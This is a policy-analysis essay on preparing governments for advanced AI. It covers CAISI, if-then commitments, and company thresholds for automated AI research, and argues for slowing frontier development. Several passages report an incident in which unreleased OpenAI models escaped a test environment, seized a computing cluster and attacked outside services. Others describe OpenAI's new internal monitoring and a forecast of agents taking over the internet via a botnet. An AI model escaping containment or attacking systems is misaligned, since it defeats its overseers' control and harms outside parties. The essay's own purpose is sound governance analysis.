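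Strengthening the US lead fits the criteria least well. Export controls cost chip companies sales whether or not AI research becomes dangerous, and more data centres would give US companies more computing power for the research that worries IFP. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks, but the extra time would help only if companies or the government used it to be more careful.

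IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish much more about the automation of their research, but it opposes requiring most of this by law. The legal duties it supports would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which unreleased models broke out of a test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services. As introduced that month, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would have required companies to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.

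IFP wants CAISI to be the central source of AI expertise for the whole government. For example, CAISI would tell the health agencies what models can do in biology and the Treasury how they might affect banks. IFP would also let CAISI place staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and how the companies use unreleased models. CAISI would coordinate a network of outside evaluators and sign contracts with companies to support safety and security work. IFP considers CAISI's independence and access to senior officials more important than its size.

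### Pacing by moving resources

Pacing usually means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without halting it. IFP proposes a narrower version, in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for that research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider giving it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research.

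Some of those resources would go into diffusion, which means running existing models for customers and developing new applications. The rest would go into making further automation safer, through better safety techniques or stronger defences in society. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to keep jumps like the one in cyber capabilities that came with Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

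A plan that takes effect only when AI reaches certain thresholds could appeal to people who disagree about the risks, because those who think the thresholds are far away would expect to give up nothing. It also asks companies to redirect their resources rather than leave them idle. But the report says little about the incentives. It mentions funding computing power for companies' safety teams, yet a single rack of the latest AI hardware can cost over $3 million. CAISI's whole proposed annual budget would buy fewer than 28, which wouldn't change how a leading company uses its computers. IFP accepts that managing a reallocation would take much more money and staff. It would probably also take new laws, taxes or purchasing policies, which are the kind of decisions that building capacity first is supposed to postpone.

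Diffusion could also undo some of the effect, because companies that sell more AI services earn more revenue, which they can spend on more research once the restriction ends. Pacing of this kind would allow more time for safety work, provided that companies used the time for it.

### Awareness, agility and incident response

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, starts from national security. Private companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States and employ most of the people who understand advanced AI, so the government depends on them to learn about threats it is responsible for managing. The report identifies three capacities the government needs.

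Situational awareness is the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks. Companies currently share information voluntarily, but Egan and colleagues expect this to weaken as companies have more to lose by being open. They want the White House science office and CAISI to draft a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails.

Policy agility is the ability to change policy quickly when the risks change. One recommendation is to prepare contingency plans for particular AI emergencies, so that officials have options to choose from when one happens. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an emergency. Another recommendation is to hold regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and non-profits work through a simulated emergency together.

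Egan and colleagues think these proposals would protect AI development as well as the public. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back for decades, and they fear that an AI disaster could provoke a similar backlash. The executive branch could start on all three proposals without waiting for Congress, although it would probably need a new law to make companies hand over information. Exercises and contingency plans are especially useful when a milestone comes early, because they help governments respond faster to a crisis that nobody predicted.

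### What can wait for more capable AI

Winter and Bullock would put off decisions until governments know more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research non-profit, examine a more ambitious kind of delay, in which people leave problems to future AI systems that might solve them better. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while human institutions kept working at roughly their usual speed. At ten times the normal pace, leaders would have about 31 hours to handle a crisis equivalent to the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

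Besides losing control of AI, the challenges they have in mind include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, a race to claim resources in space, and the question of how to treat digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. Much of this can wait. If a problem will arise only after trustworthy AI advice is available, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, work on it today is likely to be wasted.

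Other problems have to be dealt with earlier. A new weapon or a seizure of power might come before AI is good enough to help prevent it, and whoever had seized power might not want impartial advice. Some opportunities also disappear. Countries and companies may find it easier to agree to share power, or resources in space, before they know who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work on preventing extreme concentrations of power to begin now, and decision-makers to start using helpful AI tools early.

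By this reasoning, governments can wait to write detailed rules for technologies that don't exist yet, but they should start hiring experts now. Even a government that plans to rely on AI advice will need people who can judge whether the advice is trustworthy. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also implies a limit to keeping options open, because some options expire unless somebody acts on them.

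### CAISI's role, budget and staff

CAISI is central to nearly all the American proposals. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration reorganised and renamed it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although most of the policy literature calls it CAISI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it, says that leading companies voluntarily work with CAISI to evaluate their most capable models before release. CAISI also coordinates testing with the defence and intelligence agencies.

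The centre's budget is far smaller than its supporters want. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the figures Congress has considered, and IFP has estimated the cost of a limited and a full version of the centre's tasks.

| Proposal or source of funds | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Total funding for fiscal 2026, including part of a government loan | About $15 million |
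| House bill, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| America First Policy Institute's recommendation | $50–100 million |
| IFP's full version | At least $84 million |
| Amendment to the House bill, later withdrawn | $100 million |

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but the $20 million it authorises would not cover even IFP's limited version, and Congress can later appropriate less. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

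IFP's full version would employ 184 people at about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At that rate, a $10 million budget would support about 22 people. NIST says only that the present teams are small, so this is a rough guide to scale. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times its budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Hardly anyone publicly argues for keeping it so small. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has asked for more money for it, and so has *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine.

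### Does preparation cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They say that even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, the 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

That is a very strong claim. It requires a measure to be worth 20,000 times its cost when it works, which for one year of CAISI at $84 million would be $1.68 trillion. A transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution could involve sums that large, but nobody can estimate how much difference CAISI alone would make. A more modest claim is enough to justify the spending. At the same odds, one year of CAISI would break even if it prevented $1.68 billion of damage when it worked, and a single serious cyber-attack can do more damage than that.

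The same reasoning makes small risks of harm important. If the stakes are so high that a 5% chance of helping justifies almost any expense, then a 5% chance of doing equally large harm cancels the benefit. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, and they are right to call the financial cost small. But whether the policy is a good one depends little on that cost and much more on whether the new capacity could make things worse.

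Most of the measures would also place only a small burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send what Winter and Bullock describe as one email every few months. The companies would have needed test results and security information to write it, but they already run many such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details without objecting to the basic idea. Audits would take more work, public disclosure could reveal trade secrets, and whistleblower laws could lead to some frivolous lawsuits. The size of all these burdens depends heavily on how well legislators write the rules.

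Building government capacity also takes political attention and skilled people, which are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a budget. Lawmakers in both parties, the president's science adviser and a leading AI company all support a stronger CAISI, but Congress still hasn't agreed on how much money to give it. Very few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and companies can pay them many times a government salary. Some of CAISI's hires would otherwise have done safety work at a company or an independent evaluator, so hiring them takes some expertise away from those organizations.

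Preparation therefore costs little money and puts a fairly small burden on companies, but it takes political effort and scarce expertise. The case for funding CAISI is still strong, because the sums are small and better information would help under almost any later policy. The case is much weaker for "almost unlimited" spending on everything that might preserve an option.

### Misuse and capture

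Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) wrote in July that nobody could promise agencies would never abuse new powers. Their main answer is that most of the measures give governments information and expertise without giving them much power over anyone. They also rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left any large expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals. One reason was a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers in a real AI emergency, and Winter and Bullock admit there is no complete solution to this problem. They suggest allowing officials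 to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

The recent history of CAISI suggests that political supervision can be a danger. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

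In November, ABC News reported, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could now alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. NIST still issues draft guidance through the centre and has posted an item about a Chinese model released that month. If the centre were to publish findings about foreign models but not American ones, the public would get a very misleading picture.

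Defenders of the change say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. IFP had asked for a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, but together with more autonomy. The administration seems to be providing the access while putting the autonomy at risk. White House oversight is one of the two safeguards Winter and Bullock name for American agencies, but it doesn't prevent interference from the White House itself. That leaves Congress, which could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its methods and any findings that are safe to release. These measures would cost almost nothing, and without something like them, a larger budget might only make a politically controlled testing body look more authoritative.

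### Capacity that nobody uses

Governments may also build expertise and then ignore it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision before one frontier model went offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision. To solve that problem, someone with authority had to be obliged to consider the results, and better tests alone would not have been enough.

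Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of the capacity will have been unnecessary if transformative AI never arrives. That would be a tolerable mistake. Ten years of CAISI at $84 million a year would cost $840 million, less than 0.3% of what Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to invest in AI in 2025 alone. Some of the work would be useful anyway, because the government needs to evaluate existing AI systems.

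It would be much worse if a danger became clear and the government's experts understood it but had no legal power to respond. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and argue that Congress should not block state AI laws before it has a federal replacement, because Congress would be slow to correct the mistake. But a Congress that slow may also fail to pass new rules when its experts say they are needed. The strategy depends on governments moving quickly from preparation to regulation, which is one of the hardest steps in the United States.

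Writing if-then commitments into regulation, an item on Winter and Bullock's list, is a partial remedy. It would give the experts' findings legal force without restricting anyone yet. It would also require governments to decide much earlier what evidence should count and how they would respond to it.

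## The case for agreeing on triggers in advance

The purpose of an if-then commitment is to decide what evidence should count before anyone's money or reputation depends on the test result.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy based on it followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gives a much fuller account. Holden Karnofsky wrote it in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had helped METR develop the idea, was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

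### How a commitment is built

The basic commitment is that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. A usable commitment must specify the trigger capability (which Karnofsky calls a tripwire), the tests for it, the response, and who checks the results and enforces the response.

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it, so a widely available AI adviser could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. The trigger is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that their attempt to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon would have a substantial chance of success, which Karnofsky suggests means more than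 10%. The person probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

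Testing is the hardest part because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. A more practical version has volunteers do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless substitutes. Human experts can also play a future AI and advise volunteers over chat, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry and biology.

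A model that fails these simple tests probably can't coach a weapon-maker, but one that passes may still be far from able to. Results can also mislead because testers don't draw out everything a model can do, or because the model has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the response is due when tests suggest the capability is near.

Karnofsky looked first to company boards and outside auditors for enforcement, and later to regulators. Voluntary commitments were meant to help companies find out which tests and safeguards worked. Industry standards would follow, and governments could then write the proven parts into law, perhaps from late 2026.

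Agreeing on triggers in advance, like IFP's version of pacing, can appeal to people who disagree about when a capability will arrive. Those who think it never will would expect to pay for little more than tests.

### Six candidate thresholds

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve a commitment:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
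- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it

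Only the last item on Karnofsky's list concerns automated research. He left out research in fields other than AI to keep the list short, treating some capabilities as good early signs of others. But AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics while still doing poorly at open-ended AI research, so automated AI research can't serve as an early sign of automated research in every field.

Two of the criteria for the list closely match the cost-loss rule. The potential damage has to be very large, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards also have to be difficult to implement. If a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, people should take it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

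Karnofsky also wanted each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest practical test of the relevant capability. A test of weapons advice might have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still pose little real-world danger, but with no harder test available, Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the threshold and act accordingly.

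Karnofsky concedes that agreeing on triggers in advance works best for sudden catastrophes that people can prevent, and less well for harms that build up through many small incidents. Job losses from broad task automation would probably build up gradually.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

Sixteen companies had promised by 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind, and METR later counted twelve developers that had done so. The latest published versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for automated AI research.

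| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Faster progress | Twice the rate without significant AI help, observed or expected | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |
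| Earlier level | None | Help equal to a strong mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Alert thresholds set slightly below each level |
| Response | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, with public reports | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Stronger security, plus a reasoned safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

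Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power and triple their efficiency each year, a ninefold gain. Because the gains multiply, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain a year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

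The three companies could reach different conclusions from the same facts. A doubling of a company's rate of progress due to AI would probably meet Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's threshold is the hardest to reach and triggers the most drastic response. Anthropic's is easier to reach, but it leads mainly to projects and reports. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing a model or using it for risky internal work, but not before developing it further.

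OpenAI's combination makes some sense under the cost-loss rule, because a halt is expensive and needs strong evidence. But a company that has been producing model generations five times faster for several months may already have gone through several generations. OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research-scientist agent, which is meant to give earlier warning.

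### What OpenAI did near its cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's framework had a serious test over cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

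Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a dispute about whether the July break-out by unreleased OpenAI models had already met the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw. Both readings are possible because OpenAI had not precisely defined "many" or "hardened" systems.

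In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in another unreleased model, Astra. Its framework called for a halt to further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI paused only part of development, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many other Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

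OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its internal work. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the flagged work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

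This was a partial slowdown, a less strict response than the framework's wording suggests. It was still expensive, and it began before OpenAI was sure that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on September 1, confirmed that it did, more than three weeks after the company tightened its controls. It is hard to say how much the framework contributed, because the July incident would have forced some of these changes anyway.

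### Anthropic's November declaration

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It had not observed the required acceleration in current models, and based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements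 are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace.

Outsiders have little information to check the decision against. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's plan at this threshold is to:

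- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined
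- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Anthropic treats the detailed goals in its safety roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, and not as hard commitments.

Anthropic has a firmer duty to obtain a full external review whenever it heavily redacts a risk report on a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded crosses the threshold. This duty may not apply after a declaration based on future models, because such a declaration may not put any existing model in that category. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still ask for a review.

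The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks. The condition about competitors is hard to meet when one of them is openly pursuing the same goal. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main aims.

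In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until it could do the same. The condition fails if even one competitor is secretive or careless.

### How version 3 weakened the promise

Anthropic's earlier rules were stricter. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant thresholds or Anthropic had already put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

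Its reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive gave TIME a similar reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's financial commitments would also make a long pause very hard to afford. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's filing listed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

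Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, advocated the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, he expected some people to be upset but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In a second essay, he complained that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

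Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, for a reason found in Karnofsky's own 2024 paper. It allowed for escape clauses, under which a company could stop honouring its commitments if a competitor that wasn't following them was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic removed its promise before that happened. Its policy states that the situation Anthropic fears, with careful developers pausing while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". To use an escape clause, a company has to point to a particular competitor, and outsiders can dispute that claim. It doesn't have to make the claim if it has already dropped the promise.

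One advantage of Version 3 over the earlier versions is that it shows where Anthropic's own plans fall short of what the company believes safety requires. Regulators could use the industry column as a first draft of the rules that Anthropic will not adopt alone.

### Vague thresholds and late tests

Wording has been a persistent problem. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, replaced it in the February 2026 rewrite and revised it again that April and July. The July revision covered a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but other causes of slowdown cancel out the gain. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the overall pace might never accelerate. It also admitted in that revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

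That revision made the threshold harder to meet, although Anthropic's reason for it was sensible. Four months later the company declared the threshold met anyway, which is some evidence that it had not made the change simply to avoid meeting the threshold.

OpenAI's version has drawn similar criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has not defined a "superhuman" research scientist clearly enough to distinguish it from models that already outperform people at narrow tasks. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest framework, likewise finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

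Vagueness matters most when the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and pays for the response. Independent evaluators would help even if the wording stayed loose, because courts and regulators routinely interpret such wording. The evaluators would also need access to evidence from inside the company, because outsiders can test a released model for weapons knowledge but cannot see how quickly the developer's research is moving.

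Karnofsky's limit evals were meant to reduce the vagueness, but fixed tests have proved hard to maintain. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science was not good enough to determine how large the buffer should be. These were reasonable responses to fast-moving technology, but they gave up part of what advocates of triggers wanted, which was to settle what would count before anyone had a stake in the result.

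Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its main levels to catch models that might cross a level before the next assessment. The company can also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the main level and the risk is acceptable. This may correct a bad test, but it may also allow a company to keep raising the threshold each time a model reaches it.

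Reversing the burden of proof is a better solution. Without waiting for conclusive tests, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could no longer rule out a Critical capability, and Anthropic declared its threshold met because it expected the acceleration to come. But a company that acts on its own forecasts could avoid acting by choosing not to make any, so this approach works well only if outsiders can examine the forecasts.

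### Would triggers written in 2020 already have gone off?

Another objection is that today's thresholds may look as arbitrary in 2032 as thresholds from 2020 would look now. Someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might have promised to halt development once AI could pass professional exams, write working software from a description or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI has since done all of these things without causing a catastrophe, so the halt would have been a mistake.

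The same thought experiment can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the 2020 author was right that AI with these abilities would be hard to control, and everyone would have found reasons to dismiss the trigger when it was met because the technology had become familiar and profitable. Someone who believes this will expect people to dismiss every later trigger too, and will see little point in waiting for the next one.

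Anthropic provides a small real example. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to keep themselves running and spread without human help. Thirteen months later, the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further tests because it had concluded that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify the stricter safeguards. It may well have been right, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would have given much the same explanation, and outsiders could not easily have told the difference.

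More recently, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, just as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI described the rewrite as extending the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and its immediate changes did make the safeguards stricter. The test of the new version will be whether it keeps the duty to halt.

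The best reply to the retroactive argument is that the imaginary 2020 commitment was badly designed. Karnofsky's criteria require a plausible route from the capability to a very large loss, and there is no such route from passing the bar exam. A fixed baseline also keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better AI. OpenAI, for example, measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021.

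The damage from a trigger that goes off too early also depends on the response it requires. Requiring better security does little damage, because a company would need much of it eventually, but halting development does a lot. The retroactive argument is therefore strong against promises to stop when AI reaches an impressive capability, and much weaker against promises to add safeguards when it reaches a dangerous one.

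Automated AI research falls between these cases. It could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but through later models whose abilities nobody knows yet. One reason Anthropic gives for the threshold is that AI research alone could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. A government that waited for a limit eval of the final danger might be too late to prepare.

### What the method has changed

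Advocates can point to changes inside companies. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have the next level of protection ready in time. Those protections now include filters on requests about chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for model weights. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of the policy, it reported both benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one kind while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. California now requires frontier developers to publish the kind of framework that began as a voluntary experiment, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

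Most of these changes concern security, monitoring and disclosure. They would be useful whether or not AI research becomes fully automated, and they are much easier to obtain than a long pause. Companies had other reasons to make some of them, including the risk that valuable model weights would be stolen. But the commitments probably sped up the work by giving safety teams a deadline that depended on the models rather than the company's budget cycle.

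Setting a deadline does not always ensure that safeguards are ready in time. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the Critical safeguards for later, with a halt as the fallback. About 16 months passed before Astra came near the threshold, and OpenAI was still defining stronger security requirements in the weeks before its August announcement. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 against assuming that the commitments would be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years.

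Writing the triggers into law would stop companies from dropping them when they become expensive, and IFP's proposed federal guidelines could be a starting point. But Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research four times since introducing it, and a legislature could not keep up with that. A workable law would probably fix the duty to respond in statute and let an agency update the definitions and tests. The agency would have to publish its reasons for each change, so outsiders could see whether it was correcting a bad threshold or weakening a good one.

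## The case for slowing frontier development now

A trigger is of little use if nobody knows how to slow AI development once a company reaches it. That was roughly the situation in the summer of 2026. By December, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed limits on how fast AI should improve, and a California senator had introduced a bill that would impose some limits starting in April 2027.

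### From an option to a proposal

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call openly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It wanted the option available but left the decision about whether to pause for later. Scientific American reported that Anthropic gave few details. The company cited missile treaties as a loose model and said all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed.

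The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also asked only for the tools to slow development. Its signatories, eventually more than 1,300, wrote that society might need to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had a way to slow everyone together. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

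The letter's careful wording attracted signatories who disagreed about whether to slow down at all. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he believed survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the letter played down the danger.

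*How to pace the US frontier*, drafted within about a week by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, provides some of the missing tools. The forecasters still disagreed about whether to use them. Some thought that pacing aggressively straight away would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slowing frontier development. He proposed three steps: put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic was already doing.

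### Two reasons for slowing

Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which supports this claim for one company. His second reason is the July incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked other companies' systems.

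The incident did little damage, but Amodei fears what a similar group of more capable agents could do. He thinks that within six to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that capabilities grow while alignment stays about as bad as it was in July. OpenAI has tightened its monitoring since then, but it is unclear whether the new controls would work against much more capable agents.

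Amodei would slow down now because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers had little to learn from them about controlling dangerous AI. He believes that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

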